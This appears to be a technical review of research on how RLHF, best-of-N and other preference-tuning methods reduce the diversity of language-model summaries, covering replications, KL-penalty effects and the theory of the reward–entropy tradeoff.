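Kirk and colleagues took this small drop as evidence of the mode collapse that janus had described, in which a model falls into one style whatever the input. They believed they were the first to show rigorously that RLHF in particular causes such collapse across inputs. The drop fits that description in direction but not in size, because a model that answered every prompt with a wedding party would lose far more than a few hundredths of embedding diversity.

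### Best-of-16 as a control

Best-of-16 selects summaries with the reward model but uses no reinforcement learning, so it tests whether the reward model could cause the loss of diversity by itself. If the reward model always favoured the same style, best-of-16 would also make summaries of different posts more alike. In the LLaMA experiment, its across-input diversity was similar to or higher than SFT's on both EAD and embedding diversity, so the reward model alone can't explain the drop under RLHF.

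Kirk and colleagues plotted best-of-16 only for across-input diversity, where RLHF had lost little. For per-input diversity, where RLHF had lost about half its EAD, they plotted only SFT and RLHF. A reward model could easily make summaries of a single post more alike while leaving summaries of different posts as varied as before. For instance, it might always give higher scores to summaries that open with the poster's age and relationship and close with their question. Sixteen best-of-16 summaries of one post would then look alike, but they would still differ from summaries of other posts, which describe other people with other questions. Testing this would have taken 256 candidate summaries per post, sixteen for each of the sixteen summaries kept.

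Best-of-16 is also a much gentler intervention than PPO. Picking the best of $N$ samples can move the output distribution only so far from the model that wrote them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N = 16$, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the SFT model is at most about 1.8. During PPO training, the divergence rose to approximately 15. Best-of-N would need at least nine million candidates to reach that level. It might well have lost diversity too if it had optimised as hard as PPO, so the control can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of heavy optimisation.

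Best-of-16 reached a higher win rate than PPO while moving only a short distance from the SFT model, so much of the distance that PPO covered apparently did not improve quality as judged by GPT-4. The comparison isn't exact, because best-of-16 sampled at temperature 0.7 and so started from a sharper distribution than the SFT model has at temperature 1.

### The KL penalty

Kirk and colleagues trained RLHF models with the KL penalty coefficient β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Across this range, a stronger penalty lowered diversity and generally lowered quality as well. This is surprising because a larger β keeps the model closer to the SFT model, which was much more diverse, and so should preserve diversity while lowering reward somewhat.

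The result is unlikely to hold for the penalty in general. With a large enough β, the best solution is to stay at the SFT model, whose EAD was about twice that of the RLHF model. Diversity must therefore rise again at some point as β grows if PPO finds something close to the best solution, which it apparently did not do in these runs.

In other experiments, a stronger KL penalty preserved diversity, as expected. Perez and colleagues had already used a strong penalty to keep their questions varied. *SuperHF* (2023), which replaces PPO with repeated rounds of supervised training, reports that models trained without a penalty earned the highest rewards but collapsed to very similar outputs. With a coefficient of 0.35, the outputs were almost exactly as varied as those of the base LLaMA model and earned slightly less reward. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)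 used reinforcement learning and found that raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity more than raising the sampling temperature during training did. That paper cites Kirk and colleagues for the claim that the KL penalty strongly influences the balance between diversity and alignment, but doesn't mention that a stronger penalty reduced diversity in their sweep.

The coefficients can't be compared directly between these papers, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Still, the sweep shows at most that adjusting β failed to recover diversity in this PPO setup. Kirk and colleagues concluded only that improving the tradeoff may need more sophisticated methods.

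### The replication with OPT models

In an appendix, Kirk and colleagues repeat the summarisation experiment with five OPT models, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They split the Reddit data in two in three different ways, each time training on one part and testing on both. The training part consists of posts shorter than 245 words in the first split, posts with below-median sentiment in the second, and in the third, posts from the forum r/relationships, which make up about 60% of the data. These shifts are milder than the one from Reddit to news.

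A separate reward model, trained on all the comparisons, scored quality in place of GPT-4. It probably shares some preferences and errors with the reward models used in RLHF and best-of-N, so it may overrate both methods. At the largest model size, best-of-N (here with N = 64) ranked first, RLHF second and SFT third, as with LLaMA. At intermediate sizes, RLHF ranked first.

Unlike the LLaMA results, the OPT diversity scores come with exact values, averaged over the three splits. This is the per-input diversity:

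| Parameters | EAD, SFT | EAD, RLHF | Embedding, SFT | Embedding, RLHF | NLI, SFT | NLI, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.26 | −1.08 |
| 350M | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.96 |
| 1.3B | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.00 |
| 2.7B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −1.07 |
| 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −1.54 |

The SFT models look much like the LLaMA one, but the RLHF models were far less diverse than their LLaMA counterpart. The largest had an EAD of 0.07, and sixteen identical summaries would have an EAD of about 0.06, because every n-gram would appear sixteen times. Even at temperature 1, then, the model wrote nearly the same summary of a given post every time. A base model almost the same size as LLaMA 7B, tuned by the same people with nearly the same recipe, lost much more of its diversity, so the size of the loss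 evidently depends on details that the experiment didn't isolate.

NLI diversity also fell for OPT, though it had not for LLaMA. The scores in the two experiments are on different scales (about 0.90 for LLaMA, below 0.4 for every OPT model), so Kirk and colleagues may have calculated them differently. The negative OPT scores mean that the summaries mostly entailed one another, as near-copies would.

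The smallest reward models, with 125 million and 350 million parameters and 80% of their layers frozen, picked the preferred summary 48.2% and 49.8% of the time, no better than chance. Best-of-N therefore improved quality only in models with more than 350 million parameters. RLHF still cut EAD from about 0.8 to 0.15 at both of the smallest sizes, as large a loss of diversity as at 1.3 billion parameters, where the reward model was somewhat better. The loss at the smallest sizes can't have resulted from matching human preferences more closely. It looks more like an effect of using PPO with any fixed reward that it can optimise freely.

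The across-input results are much less uniform, as the embedding diversity shows:

| Parameters | SFT | Best-of-64 | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 350M | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1.3B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 2.7B | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 6.7B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

Kirk and colleagues describe the RLHF models as consistently less diverse than the SFT models on this measure, but that holds only for the four smaller sizes. At 6.7 billion parameters, the two models have the same score on this measure, as well as on EAD (0.87) and NLI diversity (0.32). The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were as varied as the SFT model's, even though its summaries of any one post barely varied. Since this is the OPT model closest in size to LLaMA 7B, the result weakens the claim that RLHF causes mode collapse across inputs. The replication strongly supports the per-input finding.

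Best-of-64 scored 0.01 to 0.03 below SFT at every model size, whereas best-of-16 had matched or exceeded SFT in the LLaMA experiment. Selection by a reward model can therefore slightly reduce across-input diversity, at least with more candidates. At 6.7 billion parameters, it reduced this diversity more than RLHF did.

### Instruction following

Kirk and colleagues also studied models that follow general instructions. They used LLaMA 7B models from AlpacaFarm, a project that had already trained SFT and RLHF versions, and tested them on three sets of instructions. The first set resembled the training data, the second came from a mixture of public datasets, and the third contained multi-step requests, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. RLHF beat best-of-16 on all three sets, whereas best-of-16 had beaten RLHF on summarisation.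 SFT came last. On the multi-step requests, the RLHF model's win rate also fell much less than the SFT model's.

In initial experiments, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity between the instruction-following models, and they report no scores. They suspect that the measures were at fault. Most diversity measures suit texts of about a sentence, while answers to instructions are usually much longer. RLHF models also tend to write longer answers than SFT models, and most of the measures are sensitive to length. This explanation is plausible, since the human-written summaries in the Reddit data are only 24 to 48 tokens long. But they did not test it, which they could have done by comparing answers of equal length. RLHF may instead have reduced these models' diversity little or not at all, in which case the summarisation result would be less general than it appears.

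The missing result also affects how to read the abstract, in which Kirk and colleagues describe a tradeoff "between generalisation and diversity". The main evidence that RLHF generalises better, meaning that it loses less quality on unfamiliar inputs, comes from the multi-step instructions. The loss of diversity was found in the LLaMA summarisation experiment, where the generalisation gaps were about the same for every method. No single task in the LLaMA experiments shows both effects. Summarisation does show a tradeoff between overall quality and diversity, but only when SFT is compared with RLHF.

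### What the comparison leaves open

Kirk and colleagues never compared the methods at equal quality, which is the largest gap in the experiment. They measured diversity at one temperature, but changing the temperature trades quality against diversity in any model. In their best-of-16 tests, for example, candidates drawn at 0.7 gave better final summaries than candidates drawn at 1. The SFT model by itself would probably also write better and less varied summaries at 0.7. Suppose that it matched RLHF's win rate at that temperature and still had an EAD of 0.6. RLHF would then lower EAD by 0.2 at equal quality, half the drop measured at temperature 1. If SFT couldn't match RLHF's win rate at any temperature, RLHF would reach a quality that SFT can't. Testing each model at a few temperatures would have distinguished these cases.

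Measurements of diversity during training would also have helped. PPO's reward had levelled off by about step 250, but the training plot continues past step 600. If diversity kept falling after the reward stopped rising, stopping earlier would have preserved some of it without lowering the reward. Kirk and colleagues also chose the RLHF learning rate from five candidates by reward alone. They would therefore have rejected a run with slightly less reward and much more diversity. Neither choice is unusual, but together they make the published RLHF model an example of PPO under ordinary practice in 2023, and weaker evidence of the best PPO could do.

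The diversity scores are all automatic, with no human ratings of variety. This is a minor worry for the per-input result, because EAD and embedding diversity agree and the drop is very large. It matters more for the across-input result, where the difference is only a few hundredths. The error bars on the per-input plots show how much scores vary between posts, not between training runs, but Kirk and colleagues report little variation between repeated SFT and RLHF runs in the OPT experiments.

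Kirk and colleagues did not measure the base model's diversity, so the experiment shows only how diversity changed after SFT. They acknowledge that they tested only SFT, RLHF and best-of-N, and that they offer no theoretical explanation. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) extends the comparison to several other tuning methods, including DPO. The loss of diversity may be smaller with newer models and training recipes. In the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, per-input EAD on the same Reddit data fell from 0.90 after SFT to 0.84 in the final instruction-following model.

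### An "inherent tension", or a defect of current methods?

Kirk and colleagues write in their introduction that their findings reveal an "inherent tension" between generalisation and diversity, but the same sentence limits this tension to "current fine-tuning techniques". Their conclusion also calls the tradeoff inherent, then adds that "it is unclear whether this tradeoff is a fundamental one" or a deficiency of current methods. The evidence supports a claim only about current techniques. The experiment tested three methods, so it can't show that quality and diversity are incompatible under every method, as the phrase "inherent tension" might suggest on its own.

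Some of Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that the loss of diversity is a defect of the training. Best-of-16 had the best quality and no less across-input diversity than SFT, PPO moved much further from the SFT model than best-of-16 did but had a lower win rate, and the tiny OPT models lost their diversity when trained on a nearly random reward. There is also reason to expect that higher quality limits diversity at some point, because a model that never writes the weaker summaries that SFT sometimes writes has fewer summaries to choose from. The experiment didn't measure how much diversity is possible among the good ones.

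Kirk and colleagues suspected that both explanations are partly right, in that a quality–diversity frontier exists and current methods fall short of it. In the meantime, they recommended choosing between RLHF and SFT according to the intended use. They favoured RLHF for chatbots, which must handle unfamiliar requests, and SFT for generating stories and varied test questions. They thought researchers could approach the frontier either by improving the quality of SFT or by making RLHF more diverse.

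## Summarisation with newer models and other tuning methods

Kirk and colleagues tested RLHF, SFT and best-of-N on models from 2022 and 2023. They did not test whether newer models lose diversity in the same way, or whether other preference-tuning methods behave like PPO. In January 2026, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras published the fullest test of both questions, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They repeated Kirk's per-input measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from 2024.

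### The methods compared

Besides SFT, DPO and PPO, the study covers three newer methods. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) resembles DPO but learns from single outputs, each labelled desirable or undesirable, instead of pairs. ORPO (odds-ratio preference optimisation) drops DPO's reference model and adds to the ordinary SFT loss a term that pushes the chosen output above the rejected one. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is reinforcement learning like PPO, but instead of training a second network to predict the expected reward, it compares each output's reward $r_i$ with the average for a group of $G$ outputs to the same input:

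$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four summaries of a post receive rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the best has $A_i = 1.4$, the worst has $A_i = -1.4$, and the other two have $A_i = 0$. Training then makes the best summary more likely and the worst less likely.

DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which train the model on a fixed set of outputs. PPO and GRPO are online methods, in which the model keeps writing new summaries during training and a reward model scores them.

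### Training on Reddit and testing on news

In the basic version of the experiment, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras ran SFT on TL;DR, tuned the resulting model on human comparisons of TL;DR summaries, and tested it on both Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged each summary against the human-written one. They measured diversity only on the news articles. The last row of the table shows results for an SFT model that was also trained on news articles and their human-written summaries.

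| Method | Win rate, Reddit (%) | Win rate, news (%) | EAD, news | Embedding diversity, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6 | 57.3 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

The win rates come from the January version of the paper and the diversity scores from a later one. The two versions list different settings for some methods (PPO's KL coefficient is 0.01 in one and 0.10 in the other), so the win rate and diversity scores in a row may come from slightly different models.

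All five preference-tuned models were less diverse than the SFT model they started from, on both measures. This agrees with Kirk's main finding and extends it to methods that use no reinforcement learning. The drop in embedding diversity under PPO was about as large as in Kirk's LLaMA experiment, though EAD fell less.

The methods varied widely in how much quality they gained relative to the diversity they lost. KTO raised the win rate by 21 points on Reddit and 15 on news while losing only 0.05 of embedding diversity. ORPO lost 0.14 and gained almost nothing on either dataset, which suggests that tuning does not reduce diversity only by making summaries better.

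PPO's results are the oddest. Kirk's RLHF model beat SFT on both datasets, but here PPO's win rate on Reddit, its training data, was 15 points below SFT's and no better than the base model's (45.0%). On news it had the highest win rate of the five. The paper counts this as good generalisation because the generalisation gap is negative, but a model can also get a negative gap by doing badly on its training data. When the same researchers repeated the win-rate tests on Olmo 3, PPO did slightly better than SFT on both datasets, so the poor Reddit result is probably due to a fault in this run or its reward model.

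The January version also concluded that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity, with both PPO and GRPO ahead of DPO and ORPO by about 0.10. In the later figures, GRPO still leads DPO, but PPO has the lowest diversity of all. The later version therefore recommends only GRPO as the preference method that best balances diversity and generalisation.

### Comparing models of similar quality

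Some of the drop from 0.46 occurred because the starting score was inflated. The SFT model trained only on Reddit wrote poor news summaries, and poor outputs tend to raise automatic diversity scores. When the SFT data included news, the win rate on news rose from 36% to 57% without any preference tuning. Embedding diversity fell to 0.31, while EAD stayed the same.

This better SFT model allows a rough comparison of diversity at equal quality, which Kirk and colleagues never made. Its news win rate was within three points of those of DPO, GRPO and PPO. Its wording was the most varied of the four, with an EAD of 0.87 against 0.63 to 0.75 for the others. Its summaries were more varied in meaning than those of DPO and PPO but slightly less varied than those of GRPO. At this level of quality, preference tuning still reduced variety of wording, but whether it reduced variety of meaning depended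 on the method.

The comparison has two flaws. Only the SFT model had seen news articles. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras also judged quality on summaries sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9, but measured diversity at temperature 1. A model whose summaries get much worse at the higher temperature would get credit for variety in outputs that the judge never saw.

Another experiment used only news summaries for SFT, then tuned on the Reddit comparisons. All five preference methods left diversity on news almost unchanged from SFT, with EAD between 0.75 and 0.77 and embedding diversity of 0.30 or 0.31. Quality still improved, with GRPO raising the news win rate from 54.9% to 63.1% and PPO raising it to 60.1%. Because the preferences came from Reddit, however, any loss of diversity was most likely to appear on Reddit posts, where nobody measured it.

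The ranking of methods is not very reliable either. Each result comes from a single training run with a fixed seed, and small changes to the training stages had large effects. With Llama, DPO after SFT on news won 67.8% of the Reddit comparisons, and adding SFT on Reddit between the two stages raised this to 91.9%. With Olmo 3, DPO won 40.7% after SFT on Reddit, slightly less than SFT alone, but 87.8% after SFT on both datasets. The researchers conclude that the choice of training data for each stage matters more than the choice of tuning method.

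No human compared the summaries. The later version of the paper includes a human check of GPT-5-nano, but on answers to engineering and cooking questions, where individual annotators agreed with it 62% to 80% of the time. All the models were small, and the researchers tuned them with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

### Learning from a stronger model's summaries

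Human comparisons are available for Reddit summaries but not for news. Pseudo-labelling replaces them with the output of a stronger model, called the teacher. In this study, the teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which wrote three summaries of each news article. Each became the preferred summary in a training pair, with the human-written highlights as the rejected one. No person or model compared the summaries to assign these labels, but on a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's summary 96.5% of the time.

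Llama-3.1-8B, the student, first went through SFT on the teacher's summaries and then through preference tuning on the pairs. For PPO and GRPO, a reward model learned from the pairs and scored summaries that the student wrote itself. These are the results on news:

| Method | Win rate (%) | EAD | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.4 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 78.5 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 83.0 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
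| ORPO | 82.4 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 61.4 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 80.2 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

SFT, KTO and ORPO had the highest win rates on news in the study, with GRPO and DPO a few points behind. SFT and the three offline methods (DPO, KTO and ORPO) had by far the lowest diversity. An embedding diversity of 0.07 means that pairs of summaries of the same article had an average cosine similarity of 0.93.

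The high win rates should be discounted somewhat, because the test compares each summary with the human-written one, and training had used human-written summaries as the examples to avoid. The SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO students also won over 95% of the comparisons on Reddit posts, which were absent from this training. They had apparently learned a general style that GPT-5-nano tends to choose, and they needed little data to learn it. With a tenth of the pseudo-labelled data, the SFT model's win rate on news was 83.7%.

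SFT alone was enough to cause the whole collapse in diversity. SFT was the diverse method in Kirk's experiment, but that experiment used summaries written by thousands of Reddit users as training examples. The examples here came from one model, sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9, and these settings had already removed the less likely summaries. Since SFT pushes a model to cover the variety in its examples, less varied examples should produce less varied output. DPO, KTO and ORPO started from this SFT model and left its diversity roughly unchanged.

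Preference tuning may still have contributed to the loss of diversity, because the teacher was an instruction-tuned chat model and may have lost diversity in its own training. The published diversity scores cover only the students. Measuring how much of their loss came from the teacher would require sampling sixteen of the teacher's summaries for each article and scoring them in the same way.

Tuning usually reduces diversity, but PPO and GRPO started from the collapsed SFT model and ended with at least three times its embedding diversity. The paper suggests that exploration during online training explains the increase. Part of PPO's increase may simply reflect worse writing, since its news win rate fell by 22 points, while GRPO's fell by only three. (PPO's Reddit win rate is unclear, because the January version gives 71.87% in a table and 31.87% in the text.) GRPO also beat DPO on both quality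 and diversity, so a win rate of about 80% did not require DPO's near-total loss of diversity.

The length of the summaries may account for some of the collapse. The teacher was instructed to write summaries that were comprehensive as well as concise, and in the paper's three printed examples, the pseudo-labelled student's summaries are roughly two to three times as long as those of a student trained on Reddit. A 35-word summary has to leave out most of an article, so different attempts may cover different parts, whereas 100-word summaries will each cover most of the main points and so overlap more. Comparing summaries of equal length would show how much this matters.

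NLI diversity also fell, from 1.08 for SFT on Reddit to 0.88 for SFT on the teacher's summaries. The researchers regard this as an advantage, because summaries of the same article contradict each other less.

### A template shared across articles

The pseudo-labelled students also used the same form for unrelated subjects. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras give examples from a DPO model's summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football. All three summaries open with "The article discusses", then report what "the author" describes, advises or argues, and mention what the article recommends or suggests. The DPO model trained on Reddit preferences, by contrast, began its summary of the food article by judging some fads worth trying and others "bonkers".

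Exact matching found this frame in about 10% of the pseudo-labelled summaries, but in only about 0.2% of both the human-written summaries and those from the model trained on Reddit. The teacher used it 10.5% of the time, so the student reproduced it at almost exactly the teacher's rate.

This is a loss of across-input diversity, which the study's per-input scores do not measure. It is too rare to explain those scores, because nine in ten pseudo-labelled summaries lacked the exact frame, although some may have used a looser version. But it is a concrete example of a problem that win rates do not detect, because each summary is fluent and accurate enough to beat the human-written one.

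### The same comparison on Gemma and smaller Llama models

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares SFT and PPO on TL;DR as a baseline for the new method it proposes. It tests two of Google's Gemma models and two small Llama models, with ten summaries sampled at temperature 1 for each of 2,000 posts. The table shows embedding diversity, converted from the average similarity of Sentence-BERT vectors that the paper reports. Each cell gives the score after SFT and then after PPO.

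| Model | Reward | EAD | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | −0.52 → 0.90 | 0.84 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.30 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.62 → 2.02 | 0.83 → 0.66 | 0.46 → 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | −0.31 → 1.14 | 0.83 → 0.69 | 0.45 → 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 2.32 → 3.33 | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.44 → 0.33 |

Reward rose and both diversity measures fell in every model, which makes this the most consistent confirmation of Kirk's per-input result on newer models. The diversity scores here also come from Reddit posts, the kind of text the models trained on. The quality measure is weaker because PPO was optimising the same reward model that produced the scores, so they would rise even if readers saw no improvement.

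EAD fell much less than in Kirk's LLaMA experiment, where it halved, but that doesn't show that newer models are more robust. The paper used sets of ten summaries and Kirk used sets of sixteen, and smaller sets contain less repetition. The paper's plain distinct-n scores also fell by 36% to 67%, much further than EAD, although the two measures should nearly agree on sets this small. EAD values are therefore safer to compare within a paper than between papers.

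The same paper found a loss of diversity in instruction following, where Kirk and colleagues had found no meaningful difference. On UltraFeedback, a public set of instructions with rated answers, PPO lowered Gemma 2B's embedding diversity from 0.32 to 0.23 and its EAD from 0.73 to 0.65.

### When the preferences are about something else

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) used the same base model as Kirk, LLaMA 7B, but tuned it on general instructions and safety preferences. They used TL;DR only to test the models on an unfamiliar task, and fewer than 1% of the training prompts asked for a summary. They compared SFT with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO, again with sixteen outputs per post.

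At temperature 1, the diversity of summaries of Reddit posts differed little between SFT and the four preference-tuned models. Embedding diversity was 0.37 for SFT, 0.36 for DPO, 0.35 for KTO, 0.34 for PPO and 0.38 for ORPO. EAD was between 0.83 and 0.87. Quality also differed little. An automatic detector of unsupported claims passed about 81% of the summaries from each of the four preference-tuned models. For SFT, the paper gives 76% in one table and 81% in another.

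Preference tuning therefore doesn't always make a model's summaries more alike. The effect may depend on what the preferences are about, but the tuning may also have been milder than in Kirk's summarisation experiment. Janiak and colleagues set PPO's KL penalty to keep the divergence from the SFT model below 6, because the model began to refuse harmless requests at higher values. In Kirk's experiment the divergence reached about 15. The two explanations are hard to separate, since tuning that barely changes a model's summaries will neither improve them much nor make them much less diverse.

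Like Kirk, they don't report the per-input diversity of best-of-16. The detailed results leave those scores blank, and the summary table repeats the SFT model's figures for Reddit posts.

Sampling temperature affected diversity much more than any of the tuning methods did. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 cut the SFT model's embedding diversity on Reddit posts from 0.37 to 0.14. This drop was about seven times the largest that Janiak and colleagues found from preference tuning at temperature 1.

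## The view that some tradeoff is unavoidable

A model with a fixed set of possible outputs can raise their average quality only by writing the better ones more often. If it used to write them all about equally often, its outputs become less varied. On this view, some diversity would be lost even if the reward were perfect and training worked as intended.

The argument measures diversity by the entropy of the model's distribution over outputs:

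$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero if the model always writes the same output and highest if all outputs are equally likely. Its exponential, $e^H$, is the effective number of outputs, which is 4 for four equally likely summaries and close to 1 if one of them has nearly all the probability. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) defined the goal of text generation as average human-rated quality plus $\lambda$ times entropy. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how much variety matters for the task. They thought it should be large for dialogue but small, possibly zero, for summarisation.

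### The optimum of the KL-penalised objective

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a short derivation of the exact solution. Written out in full, and leaving out the post $x$, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) - \beta \log \pi(y)\big]$$

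Now define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms shows that $r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ equals $\beta \log \pi^*(y) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$-\beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match. The best possible tuned model is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies the reference probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

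In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. They point out that without the penalty, the model would collapse onto the highest-scoring output even with a perfect reward function, because putting any probability on a lower-scoring output reduces the average reward.

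### More reward for less entropy

Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to $M$ possible outputs. The KL divergence from it is then $\log M - H(\pi)$, so the objective becomes average reward plus β times entropy, minus a constant. This is the goal that Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues proposed, with β in place of $\lambda$. The optimum is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. No distribution with the same entropy can have a higher average reward, because it would then score higher on the objective than the optimum. As β falls towards zero, the optimum moves along the whole reward–entropy frontier, from equal probabilities to the best output alone.

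The example in the table has four equally likely summaries, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0. The middle columns give the probability of each summary.

| Model | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 0 | Mean reward | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.60 | 4.00 |
| β = 1 | 35% | 31% | 21% | 13% | 0.74 | 3.75 |
| β = 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0.97 | 1.84 |
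| β = 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each further gain in reward requires giving up more diversity than the last. Going from the untuned model to β = 1 adds 0.14 to the mean reward and lowers the effective number of summaries by only 0.25. Going from β = 0.1 to β = 0.01 adds 0.03 to the reward and lowers the effective number by 0.84, because the model stops writing a summary that was nearly as good as the best. At any point on the frontier, giving up a small amount of entropy raises the mean reward by about β times that amount.

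This frontier depends only on the possible outputs and their rewards, so it limits every model, regardless of how it was trained. Because a real SFT model does not give all outputs equal probability, RLHF maximises reward at a given KL divergence from that model rather than at a given entropy, and its optimum keeps the SFT model's unevenness.

### Selection without reinforcement learning

Best-of-N also narrows a model's outputs, although it changes no weights. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the resulting distribution. The probability of an output is the chance that all N candidates score no higher than it, minus the chance that all of them score lower. For the four summaries, best-of-2 gives a mean reward of 0.81 and an effective number of 3.36. These become 0.94 and 2.22 with N = 4, and about 1.00 and 1.06 with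 N = 16.

The bound on how far best-of-N can move from its source comes from looking at ranks. Let $u$ be the share of the source model's outputs that a given output beats. For a single random output, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N outputs, it has density $N u^{N-1}$, and the KL divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

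For N = 16 this is about 1.84 nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. Researchers had often treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. The formula is accurate when the source model rarely produces the same summary twice, and too high when it often does. For example, if the model can produce only four different summaries, the true divergence of best-of-16 is 1.33 nats.

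If the source model is uniform over a very large number of outputs, the KL divergence equals the entropy lost, and best-of-16 divides the effective number of outputs by about six. A model that could write a million equally likely summaries of a post would still have effectively about 160,000, and sixteen samples would look as varied as before unless the reward favoured summaries that resemble one another. An unavoidable loss can be too small to measure, which is consistent with the finding that best-of-16 kept its across-input diversity in Kirk's LLaMA experiment.

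In return for this loss, best-of-N can win up to N/(N+1) of comparisons with the source model, or 94% for N = 16, as judged by the reward model. Simpler selection is less efficient. Beirami and colleagues show that discarding the worse half of a model's outputs gives a 75% win rate at a divergence of 0.69 nats. Best-of-3 can reach the same win rate at 0.43 nats.

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) calculates that best-of-N comes within one percentage point of the highest win rate possible at the same KL divergence. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-N matches the KL-constrained optimum in an idealised limit as N grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that best-of-N can get clearly less reward than the optimum when N is small, and in one plotted example the gap closes only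 at about N = 50. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of outputs, which is all that win rate depends on, but average reward also depends on how far apart the outputs' rewards are.

### Entropy and performance in reasoning models

The frontier describes perfect training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar exchange in actual training runs. The reward in these runs came from checking answers to reasoning problems, not from human preferences. They fitted the equation

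$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $R$ is the score on test problems, $H$ is the model's average entropy over the next token, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the run. Since $e^H$ is the effective number of next tokens, the equation means that the score rises in a straight line as this number falls. At zero entropy the score reaches a ceiling of $b - a$. Cui and colleagues concluded that the models buy performance with entropy and stop improving when it runs out.

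The relation held across a fairly wide range of models. leonericsson (2025), in a blog summary of the same name, lists eleven models from four families, trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. Constants estimated from the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

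Cui and colleagues trace the fall in entropy to the tokens that training rewards. When a token that the model already favours leads to a better-than-average result, training makes it even more likely, which lowers entropy. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy, but most of the successes come from tokens that were already likely, so entropy keeps falling.

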